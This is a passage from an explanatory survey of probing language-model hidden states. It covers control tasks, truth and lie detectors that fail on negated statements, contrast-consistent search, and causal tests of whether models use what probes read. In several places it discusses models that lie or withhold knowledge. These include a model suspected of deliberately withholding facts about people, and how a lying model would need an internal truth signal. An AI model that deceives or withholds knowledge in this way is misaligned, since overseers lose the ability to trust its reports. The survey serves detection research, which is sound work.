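| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels. But the large nonlinear probe can also memorize arbitrary labels with nearly the same accuracy, so its 97.3% on the real labels is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%.

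Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate than on the first, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorize. A probe's accuracy may therefore fall towards the upper layers of a model because memorizing has become harder, even if the property is as readable as before.

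Low selectivity is harder to interpret because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, we can't tell whether the probe used the property or something else. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions selectivity as a measure. Its method, which trains a prompt instead of a classifier, scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. Judged by selectivity, it would be the worst of the probes compared, which contradicts the paper's other tests. The paper therefore suggests that success on random labels may not come only from the probe, since model states that identify each word precisely also make random labels easier to learn.

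Control tasks are less informative for probes of truth than for part-of-speech probes. With a part-of-speech probe, the same words appear in training and testing, so the probe can do well on the control task by memorizing each word's random label. A truth probe is usually tested on new statements, whose random labels it can't predict. Its control score will therefore be close to chance, as it was for Ruscio and Thompson's control probe. Beating that score shows the probe found a pattern shared by many statements, but the pattern could still be in their wording.

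A better control gives the probe only the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a step-by-step solution will help the model when copied into a run where it answers directly. States from early in the solution help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link between labels and individual states. Probes trained on the real labels beat the shuffled control by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5-7B, so they had detected more than position.

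### Hard questions and revealing words

Any probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly, including the trivia probes of Orgad and colleagues, may only be distinguishing easy questions from hard ones.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tests for this with 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62% of the questions about well-known facts, 33% of those about obscure facts, and 19% of those about events after its training data ended. The probes read the state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For comparison, Kazei also trained classifiers on the question's words, on simple features such as its length, and on its subject and expected difficulty.

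At the best of the model's 28 layers, the probe was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers. It was 3.0 points more accurate on questions about the period before the cutoff, but 2.5 points less accurate on the obscure questions. All three differences were within the variation between test sets. Picking the best layer also slightly favors the probe.

This result does not hold for every model. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, the probe's lead over the prompt features was 24.9 points for Llama-3.2-3B but 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. On trivia questions, the leads were 21.3 and 9.6 points. Size does not explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model and its lead on PopQA was only 5.8 points. Llama also refused 63% of the PopQA questions, so its probe might have been detecting refusals, but the lead was still 20.8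 points when those questions were excluded. Kazei suspects the cause is a stage in Llama's training that teaches it to refuse questions it tends to get wrong.

In Qwen3-1.7B, the clearest signal was in the last layer, where a probe distinguished upcoming refusals from wrong answers 7.4 points more accurately than the prompt features did. Kazei applied the model's readout to the probe's weights, and the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as". Qwen's refusals nearly always begin with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", so the probe was detecting the first word of the response.

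The output would have revealed this too. In samples of 30, every refusal began with a typical refusal word, compared with only 10% of the wrong answers. Predicting refusals from the first word alone would be right 95% of the time on a balanced set, while the probe was right 87% of the time on a larger sample.

### Two answers to the same question

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty, as in Gekhman and colleagues' measure K. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* makes this comparison for a version of Ouro with 48 layers and four passes. The probe read the model's states halfway through, three quarters of the way through and at the end of each pass. It used only the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, from solutions that had not stated an answer by then.

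Across 1,164 logic questions, the probe predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUC of 0.683. A baseline that used the model's confidence and features of the question, such as the length of the proof, reached 0.681. But in 73 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline. The hidden states therefore contained information about correctness beyond the difficulty of the question.

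Most of this information was also in the text. A simple classifier that used only the words of the prompt and the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of these pairs correctly. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer usually came earlier in the solution than the right one. The probe was right on 76% of the pairs where it did and 52% of the others. The probe may mostly have detected that the model was reaching a conclusion too early, which a careful reader of the text could also notice.

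On school math problems, the probe ranked only 53% of pairs correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 61%. In another version of Ouro, it ranked 57% of the logic pairs correctly. Both confidence intervals included chance (50%).

### What another model could tell us

If a probe detects only what makes a question hard, a probe trained on another model's states should work equally well. *Masked by Consensus* tests this with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The probes read the states at the last token of a question, at every fifth layer, and predicted whether one of the models would answer correctly. For two of the three models, the model's own states gave no clear advantage over another model's on the full sets of factual questions.

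One reason is that the models succeed and fail on the same questions about 80% of the time. A probe that perfectly predicted Llama's success from Llama's states would therefore also be right about Qwen 80% of the time. To remove this overlap, the researchers trained the probes on all questions but tested them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The advantage of roughly 5% on these factual questions is the share of the other model's distance to a perfect score that the probes on a model's own states closed:

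share of gap closed = (own AUC − other model's AUC) / (1 − other model's AUC)

The differences in AUC are small. When the researchers added Qwen3-32B as another source of hidden states, the three original models' leads averaged between 0.015 and 0.034 across layers. For Gemma on trivia questions, the lead of 0.034 closed 6.8% of the gap to a perfect AUC of 1, which implies an AUC of about 0.50 for the other model's probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own. The questions on which models disagree are hard to predict from any model's states.

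The advantage was close to zero in the lowest layers, appeared about 25% to 40% of the way up and tended to increase from there, which makes it relevant to the upper layers. At the best layer, it ranged from 0.030 to 0.081. There was no consistent advantage in mathematics at any depth. These probes predict whether the model will succeed, so even a large advantage would not show that the model's states contain the right answer.

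The probes rely heavily on which people and things a question mentions. When the researchers reduced the questions to their names and nouns, the probes on factual questions kept a substantial part of their performance.

### Searching for truth without labels

A probe trained on human labels may learn what people call true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this with contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels. Each yes/no question gives a contrast pair, x+ with the answer "Yes" and x− with the answer "No", of which exactly one is true. The probe assigns each copy a probability p of being true, and training minimizes the average of this loss:

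loss = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small if at least one of them is close to 0. Both are necessary, as this example shows:

| p(x+) | p(x−) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

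The second term stops a probe from assigning 0.5 to everything, and the first stops it from labeling every statement false. A probe could still reach a loss of zero by checking whether a text ends in "Yes" or "No". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average "Yes" state from all "Yes" states and the average "No" state from all "No" states. The loss does not determine which side of the probe means true, so they reported the higher of the two possible accuracies, which is always at least 50%.

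On ten datasets, probes on last-layer states were right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models. The models' own answers were right 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% after the researchers adjusted the threshold so that the models gave both answers equally often. This fairer baseline removes just over half of the probes' lead. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were hardly affected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA has one stack of layers that reads the text and another that writes the answer, and the probe used the last layer of the reading stack. This suggests that correct information can remain in the reading stack even when the model goes on to write a wrong answer, but it is not evidence about the layers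 closest to the output.

### Bananas, sheds and other people's opinions

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can satisfy the loss perfectly by tracking any yes/no feature of the questions instead of truth. Suppose half of the questions end in "Shed" and the other half in "Banana". A probe can assign 1 to x+ and 0 to x− for every "Shed" question, and the reverse for every "Banana" question. Both terms of the loss are then zero, even though the probe's answers don't depend on what is true.

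The theorem does not show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could compute the same function. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla-70B, reading layer 30 of 80, in the middle third. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Contrast-consistent search then distinguished positive from negative reviews with only 50% accuracy. Many of its probes, whose training runs differed only in their starting weights, instead identified the added word every time.

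They then replaced the random words with the opinion of a fictional expert called Alice, who thought a review was positive or negative regardless of what it said. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the prompt only described Alice's general views, and almost half of the probes predicted her opinion on texts about companies. In the explicit-opinion test, the states still contained the information about the reviews, since plots showed that positive and negative reviews formed separate subgroups, but the method had found a more prominent feature.

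In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found another unwanted feature in the upper layers of LLaMA 30b. Their pairs consisted of a simple sentence and its negation, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". At the last of the 60 layers, the probe had a loss of only 0.009 but an accuracy of 55.2%. It assigned an average probability of 0.968 to sentences without "not" and 0.035 to those with it. The probe was detecting negation, even though they had subtracted the averages as in the original method.

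*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a different normalization to repair the method. It acknowledges that once the most prominent difference between the copies is removed, the next most prominent one may not reflect the model's knowledge.

### A truth detector and the word "not"

Labels don't solve this problem if truth is correlated with another feature in the training data. Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* introduced one of the best-known truth detectors, a small nonlinear network that read a model's hidden state at the end of a statement. Their statements covered six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, and they always tested the detector on a topic left out of its training data.

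Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the detector for layers 52, 56 and 60 of LLaMA 30b. It was right 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts, but only 37% to 41% of the time on negated versions of such facts, which is worse than guessing.

A probe that only measures how well the words of a statement go together would behave like this. "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" go together with or without "not", so the probe would accept both versions. If it ignored negation completely and classified a set of facts with 82% accuracy, it would be right on about 18% of their negations. The actual detector must therefore have responded to "not", but far too little.

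More varied training data helped only partly. Levinstein and Herrmann added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set, which raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53% and 60%. They point out that no set of labelled examples can rule out every other property that a probe might be detecting. For example, a probe could detect whether a sentence is commonly believed and still score highly if the common beliefs in the data are true.

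### More plausible falsehoods

Azaria and Mitchell made most of their false statements by inserting random wrong values, which produced sentences such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced the original results and then made the test harder. For one new dataset, they chose false statements to which the model assigned about the same probability as the true ones. For another, they had the model answer trivia questions ten times each and kept the questions it got right about half the time. The table shows the detector's accuracy for Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, when it was trained and tested on the same kind of statement.

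| Statements | Layer 16 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Original true and false statements | 83% | 73% |
| More plausible false statements | 77% | 63% |
| The model's own trivia answers | 59% | 56% |

On the original statements, the model's own judgments were right only 54% to 56% of the time, depending on the prompt. These figures may understate the information in the output probabilities, because Servedio and colleagues did not adjust the threshold for the judgments.

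The lead over guessing on trivia answers is small partly because the test is fairer. Each question has both right and wrong answers, so detecting easy questions doesn't help. The lead may also be small because the researchers selected questions about which the model was especially unsure and read only the last token. Orgad and colleagues had found that probes on trivia answers often do better when they read the words that contain the answer.

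The best layer also depends on the data. For 245 statements written by OPT-6.7B, another 32-layer model, the detector's AUC was 0.68 at layer 16 and 0.77 at the last layer, whereas the middle layers did best on the original statements. A decline in the detector's performance towards the output on one dataset therefore doesn't show how well upper layers encode truth in general.

Two later papers also test how far such detectors depend on their training data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) evaluates them on reworded statements and concludes that the models' representations of truthfulness rely on "superficial resemblance". *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight linear probes on a model that plays characters with false beliefs. The probes differ mainly in what they were trained on, such as simple facts, honest and dishonest replies, or answers to the follow-up question "Did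 you lie?" The paper's subtitle names role-play failures and spurious correlations as the main problems.

### Truth probes that do transfer

Other results are more encouraging. *How well do truth probes generalise?* tests about 1,500 linear probes for Llama-2-13b-chat, using eight training methods, 18 datasets and ten of the model's 40 layers. It measures how well each probe works on datasets it was not trained on:

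recovered accuracy = probe's accuracy / accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset

Of the probes on layer 13 and above, 36% recovered more than 80% of the accuracy. The best one used layer 21, in the middle third, and recovered 92.8% on average. It was trained on a dataset about the topics of short texts, which has little in common with tasks such as comparing numbers.

The measure overstates how well a probe does, because guessing also recovers part of the accuracy. If the best probe on a dataset is right 62% of the time, a coin flip recovers 81% of that accuracy. But guessing can't explain the best results on easy datasets. On one of these, where a probe had to judge pairs of statements about cities, the best accuracy was over 99%.

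These probes could still be detecting probable sentences instead of true ones. In the discussion of *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a researcher whose datasets the paper uses describes a test of this with Llama-2-70B. When statements are negated, as in "The city of Beijing is not in China", false ones tend to be more probable than true ones. The correlation between truth and probability was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for those about Spanish translations. Probes trained on other statements often still identified the true ones, which they could not have done by detecting probable text. Truth probes also transferred better in larger Llama 2 models.

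*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise suggests that success on negated statements depends more on the model than on the probe, though it uses a lenient standard, counting any AUC above 0.5 as successful transfer. Its probes worked best at much lower layers, such as layer 33 of 80 in Llama-3.1-70B, than the ones Levinstein and Herrmann tested. Levinstein and Herrmann's detector might have done better on negated statements if they had read the middle layers.

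### When a probe finds nothing

A failed probe may have read the wrong token or layer, used too simple a formula, or had too few examples. The test with Ouro on school math problems used too small a sample to rule out much. Its interval of 45% to 61% includes chance, but also an effect almost as large as a clearly positive result would need. Kazei similarly notes that the weak results for Qwen3-1.7B apply only to the state before the answer begins. Information about correctness might appear once the model writes the words that matter.

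A model can also store a fact in its weights without the fact being linearly readable where we would expect it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on biographies of invented people, then taught them to answer questions about half of those people. If each biography had appeared in only one wording, the models could reproduce the text but correctly answered few questions about the other half. A nearly linear probe on the last layer's state at a person's name also recovered little about that person.

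When the training text described each person in several wordings and sentence orders, the models answered most of these questions correctly, and the same kind of probe could read the facts from the name. The probe could therefore read such facts when a model stored them in a suitable form. In the models trained on a single wording, the probe could read each fact only later in the biography, after the text that normally came before it.

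## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

Even a probe that passes every control shows only what a hidden state contains. To conclude that a model knows an answer and isn't giving it, we need separate evidence for each of several further steps.

| Step | Evidence it needs | What else could explain the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The property is decodable | A probe succeeds on new examples | The probe detects something that accompanies the property |
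| The model computed it | Probes on the input, or on a model with random weights, do much worse | The probe worked it out from what the state retains of the text |
| The model uses it | Changing the property in the state changes what the model does | The change damaged something else |
| The model knows it and isn't saying it | The state meets some definition of knowledge, and something keeps the property out of the output | The output probabilities already show it, or the state plays no role |

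Most probing experiments don't test whether the model uses the information a probe reads. Shrivastava and Holtzman, for example, stopped at comparing the numbers the models refused to give with the models' choices. To test use, researchers have to change the model's internal state and see what the model does. They can remove a direction from the state, copy in a state from another run, or push the state along the probe's direction.

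### Removing a direction

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They trained linear probes for a property such as part of speech, then removed each probe direction u, scaled to length 1, from the states:

new state = state − (u · state) × u

Removing the direction (0, 1) from the state (3, 1) gives (3, 0). They trained another probe on the changed states, removed its directions too, and continued until a new probe was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. BERT then predicted words from the resulting states. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

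The version of BERT tested has 12 layers and states of 768 numbers. The main test changed the last state, just before the model predicts a word. The input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy was 94% before any removal.

| Property | Guessing | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after random removal | Word accuracy after targeted removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
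| Part of speech | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Type of name | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

BERT's final step evidently relies on parts of speech, since removing that information lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by only about 4. Probes could also read where phrases start and end, but removing that information did not lower accuracy. The result for grammatical relations is weak evidence either way, because removing 738 of 768 directions ruins the state whichever ones they are.

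When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, phrase boundaries mattered slightly. Accuracy was 57.7% before any removal, 57.3% after random removal and 56.2% after the removal of phrase ends. They also removed the boundaries from lower layers and let the remaining layers run, which, with the word hidden, did the most damage around layers 5 to 7. The boundaries that probes find at the top may therefore be left over from work the model has already finished. The same could be true of any property that later layers don't erase.

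Removing a property can also destroy other information, making the property look more important than it is. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

The method can also make a property look less important than it is. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that it removes only what linear probes can find. A nonlinear probe can still read the property afterwards, and a later layer might too. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information at one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. They lost 17 to 46 points when the removal was at a higher layer,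 which left fewer layers to recover the information.

### A property that comes back

The clearest recent case of such recovery comes from an astronomy model. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) examined AION-1, a transformer with 12 blocks that processes images and brightness measurements of galaxies. They trained a readout on its final states to predict redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light that indicates its distance. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in redshift that the predictions explain.

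To test whether the spread of a galaxy's light helps with prediction, Zhang and colleagues replaced each image with a compact or a blurred spot of the same brightness. R² fell from 0.931 to 0.556 with the compact spot and 0.766 with the blurred one. Both scores are below the 0.869 that a separate readout reached without any image, so the predictions depend on the spread of the light.

They then erased the direction for this property from the output of the first block, and a linear probe's R² dropped from 0.903 to 0. After the attention part of the second block, R² was back at 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unaltered model. The erasure removed a single direction, fitted to the average over all tokens, so the second block could presumably rebuild the property from nonlinear traces or from differences between tokens.

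The erasure still lowered the score of a redshift probe at the end of the network by about 0.05, from 0.918 to 0.865. A control eraser fitted to shuffled labels lowered it by only 0.011. The redshift information that came back was thus nearly as readable as before, but it did not fully replace what the eraser had removed.

Results from the same model show why a property may still be used even when removing it from one part of the model has no effect. In the first block, one attention head's output predicted the spread of the light best, with an R² of 0.767. Silencing that head changed the redshift predictions by less than 0.002, because the other eleven heads together carried the same information, with an R² of 0.771. Silencing a different head worsened the predictions by 0.052, mostly on dusty galaxies. A linear probe could read little about dust from that head's output, so someone using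 probes to decide which head to study would have chosen the first head instead.

### Copying a state from another run

In the second kind of test, researchers run the model on two inputs. They save a hidden state from the first run, substitute it for the corresponding state in the second, and run the remaining layers. If the second run now gives the first run's answer, something in the copied state influences the answer.

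Copying a state from one run into another can change the output even if the model doesn't use the property the probe reads. In the hypothetical two-number model, the first number is the margin and the second shows the right answer, but the readout uses only the first. Copying the state (3, 1) over (2, −1) therefore raises the margin from 2 to 3. To isolate one property, the two inputs must differ in nothing else, and Harding notes that such pairs are hard to construct outside simple cases. We also have to assume that the model represented the property correctly in the run that supplied the state.

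In a standard language model, the state after the last layer feeds only the readout at its own position, because attention at later positions reads from lower layers. Copying a last-layer state at an earlier position therefore can't change a later word, however much a probe can read from that state. This applies to the forbidden words that Ramnauth and Scassellati could still detect at their own positions after the last layer.

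*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a similar pattern in vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, copying the objects' states changed the prediction, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the objects' states, but copying those states no longer affected the prediction.

### An agent's next call

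In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) applied this test to language models that act as agents. They had Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, handle customer requests in a simulated shop. The agent calls tools, for example to look up a customer and then one of the customer's orders. A call depends on an earlier one if it reuses a value that the earlier call returned, such as a customer number.

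A linear probe read the model's states just after two calls and predicted whether the later call depended on the earlier one. Using states averaged over seven layers, it had an AUC of 0.869 on 1,129 pairs of calls. Probes on single layers scored 0.864 at layer 14, 0.875 at layer 41 and 0.867 at layer 64, so the information can still be read at the top. A baseline that used only the order of the calls scored 0.792, and one that also used the tools' names scored 0.823. States from a copy of the model with random weights did not improve predictions beyond what the order of the calls gave, which suggests that training made the dependencies readable.

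However, anyone with the transcript could find them. Both calls were already in the text when the probe read the states, and Sun and Kazakov had created the labels by searching the later call for text that the earlier one returned.

The causal test used 80 pairs of runs with the same sequence of tools up to some point but one difference in the dependencies. The researchers copied the state after the earlier call from one run into the other, and the probe's score moved towards the first run's structure by up to 0.016 at layer 57. They acknowledge that a probe's score changes "nearly by construction" when the state it reads is altered, so they also let the change at layer 57 spread to later tokens and read the probe after the later call, whose state they had not replaced. The score still moved in the expected direction in 87.5% of pairs, by 0.008 on average. The agent's next call did not change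 in any case.

The shift in the probe's score is modest evidence. At layer 41, the same procedure moved the score by 0.011 in the wrong direction. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, copying at layers 60 and 78 moved it by 0.084 and 0.069. The control at layer 0 moved it by a similar amount, 0.080, although the uncertainty range included zero. Llama's next call did not change either.

Despite this result, the agents may still use the dependencies. The experiment copied the state at only one position and layer, and the returned values were still in the text, where the model could attend to them. The experiment provides good evidence that the states encode the dependencies and some evidence that the information spreads, but none that it guides what the agent does next. Sun and Kazakov likewise limit their claims to what the states represent.

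### Pushing a state along the probe's direction

The third test adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the state:

new state = state + α × u

The number α sets how far to push, and a negative α pushes the other way. In a 2023 experiment by Marks and Tegmark, for example, a model had to judge whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true. Changing the state from "true" to "false" along a candidate direction should make the model more likely to answer False.

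But a push can succeed even if the model never uses the property. In the hypothetical model, the probe trained on two examples weighted the two numbers 1 to 2. Subtracting 4 × (1, 2) from the state (3, 1) gives (−1, −7), and the answer changes from Yes to No. The answer changed because the push also lowered the first number, which is the margin, from 3 to −1. The readout ignores the second number, so pushing that number alone would have left the margin at 3. Random pushes of the same length are a common control, but they wouldn't reveal this problem, because a random direction in a state with thousands of numbers hardly changes the margin.

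The new state is also unlike any the model normally produces, since the second number was always 1 or −1 before the push. Harding warns that unusual states can cause strange behavior, and that the effect grows with the number of layers remaining. Interventions close to the output are therefore easier to interpret, but they miss any use the model has already made of the property in lower layers.

A high probe score doesn't show where an intervention will work. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examines Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images. A probe distinguished spatial tasks from logical ones perfectly at layer 5, where shifting the model's internal state also had its largest effect. But the probe worked throughout layers 0 to 15, and its score didn't predict whether an intervention would succeed. *Dissociating Decodability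 and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) finds the same gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses in models trained on sequences of balanced brackets, where researchers can compute every relevant variable exactly.

### What would make a state a belief

Even if an intervention shows that a model uses an internal state, whether the model knows something depends on what knowledge is. Philosophers usually take knowledge to require at least a true belief, so researchers have recently examined when an internal state counts as a representation or a belief.

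Carrying information about something isn't enough to represent it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age though no mind is involved. For a state to represent something in the paper's sense, the system's later operations must respond to what the state is about.

Harding turns this idea into three conditions that researchers can test with probes and interventions:

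- Information: a probe can predict the property from the states.
- Use: reducing the information about the property, while leaving other information alone, makes the model worse at its task.
- Misrepresentation: the state can be wrong about the property, and correcting it improves the output.

Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing BERT's internal state to indicate a noun should make it more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. If the change makes no difference, that explanation is wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) agrees with most of this account but drops misrepresentation as a condition and favors a task-independent definition.

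Belief is more demanding. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it treats rewordings alike and fits together logically. A model that accepts "Paris is in France" should reject "Paris is not in France".
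- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works for cities, numbers and any other subject.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

No single criterion, such as accuracy, coherence or uniformity, is enough to show that a probe reads a model's beliefs. A probe can be accurate by detecting what people commonly believe, and contrast-consistent search, which is essentially a search for coherence, can track an unrelated word instead of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein see some evidence against uniformity, since the direction for truth can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. But they regard uniformity as a partly practical criterion. If researchers learn where to look for different kinds of belief, a more complicated method of reading them could still be uniform.

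It is harder to test whether a model uses a belief than whether it uses a grammatical feature. If we change a state from singular to plural, we know the model should switch from "is" to "are". The effect of changing a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking beyond True/False answers. If we push the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, a model that uses this belief might advise someone to take a newspaper out into the rain instead of an umbrella.

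Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four criteria to current language models. They found that large models' internal states distinguish true from false statements well, and that pushing those states along the probes' directions reliably changes the models' behavior. These results support the accuracy and use criteria, although fully meeting the use criterion also requires the behavior to change in a way that a change of belief would explain.

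### A state that never affects the output

A direction in a model's last state could separate true answers from false ones perfectly, on every subject and in every wording, yet add the same amount to every logit, as in the example from Reisizadeh and colleagues' theorem. Leaving normalization aside, this direction couldn't affect any output, because no later layer uses the state.

The model knows the answers under the minimal definition that Villuri and colleagues use, because a linear probe can predict them. Under Harding's conditions, the state carries information but doesn't represent anything, since removing the signal would never make the output worse and correcting it would never make it better. The state could also fully meet Herrmann and Levinstein's first three criteria and still fail their criterion of use. They argue that a main reason to attribute beliefs to a model is that true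 beliefs help explain its success, and a signal that has no effects can't help explain that success.

On these accounts, the signal isn't a belief, but the model may still have one. If it computed the truth in a lower layer and used it there, the state in that layer could satisfy all four criteria, and the signal in the upper layers would be a trace of it, like the phrase boundaries in BERT. Even a perfect probe on the last layer can't distinguish this case from a model that never used the information, but causal tests on the lower layers could.

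A signal can affect a model's output even when the answer doesn't state the information it carries. A model that lies, for example, needs a signal for what is true in order to avoid saying it. If the model always gives the opposite of what it takes to be true, flipping that signal would make it give the right answer. The change improves accuracy, but it still shows that the model uses the signal. A causal test can therefore detect the use of withheld knowledge, as long as researchers look for any systematic change in behavior and not just a loss of accuracy.

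### Knowledge as behavior

Other researchers define a model's knowledge only in terms of its output, without reference to hidden states. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked 20 models to list every fact they knew about various subjects and compared the lists with Wikipedia and other web pages. They call their output-based definition one of several possible ones and say that the field has no consensus.

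Their results show that how much a model seems to know depends on which behavior counts. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 17.2% of the reference facts at low reasoning effort and 30.6% at high effort. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, but for no more than 16 of 100 entries in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that GPT-5.4 was deliberately withholding facts about people. That suspicion makes sense only if a model can know things it doesn't say in reply to a given prompt, so a workable behavioral definition of knowledge has to include what the model would say in other circumstances.

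Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for reading beliefs from internal states are too fragile, and that interpretability research should start from behavior instead. The truth probes that failed on negated sentences are an example of this fragility. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests for belief by checking whether a model's various outputs can be predicted from a single underlying belief state. It finds that this works well for highly capable models but less well for early ones. It also concedes that a skeptic could accept all of its results and still deny that the models believe anything.

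Herrmann and Levinstein agree that beliefs should guide behavior, but doubt that researchers could identify a model's beliefs from behavior alone. Economists can give people a reason to state their real beliefs by offering money for accurate predictions. A model can't receive the money, and the offer may not work as an incentive. Models can also justify a decision with reasons that played no part in it. However, researchers can inspect and change every number in a model, and they don't have that kind of access to a brain.

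Part of this reply is now out of date. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein could describe language models as systems that do no long-term planning and only output token probabilities. The agents that Sun and Kazakov studied look up customers and change their orders over many steps, which gives an observer much more behavior to interpret.

Another objection to both camps is that a model trained to predict text can't have beliefs at all. Levinstein and Herrmann reject this argument and treat whether models have beliefs as an empirical question, because a system's training goal doesn't determine how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, for example, but humans track the truth about many things because it helps them. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) cites a more cautious view by Goldstein and Levinstein, who find it plausible that language models have mental representations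 but leave open whether any of these are beliefs.

A signal that can't affect any output isn't knowledge under either the behavioral definition or the use criterion. The two can differ when a state would affect the output only in circumstances nobody has tested, such as a prompt that would make a model reveal a secret. Someone who relies on behavior has to find that prompt, while someone with access to the hidden states can change the relevant one and see whether the output changes. But that is also an observation of behavior, so the disagreement is partly about whether a model's behavior after researchers alter its state counts as evidence of what it knew before.
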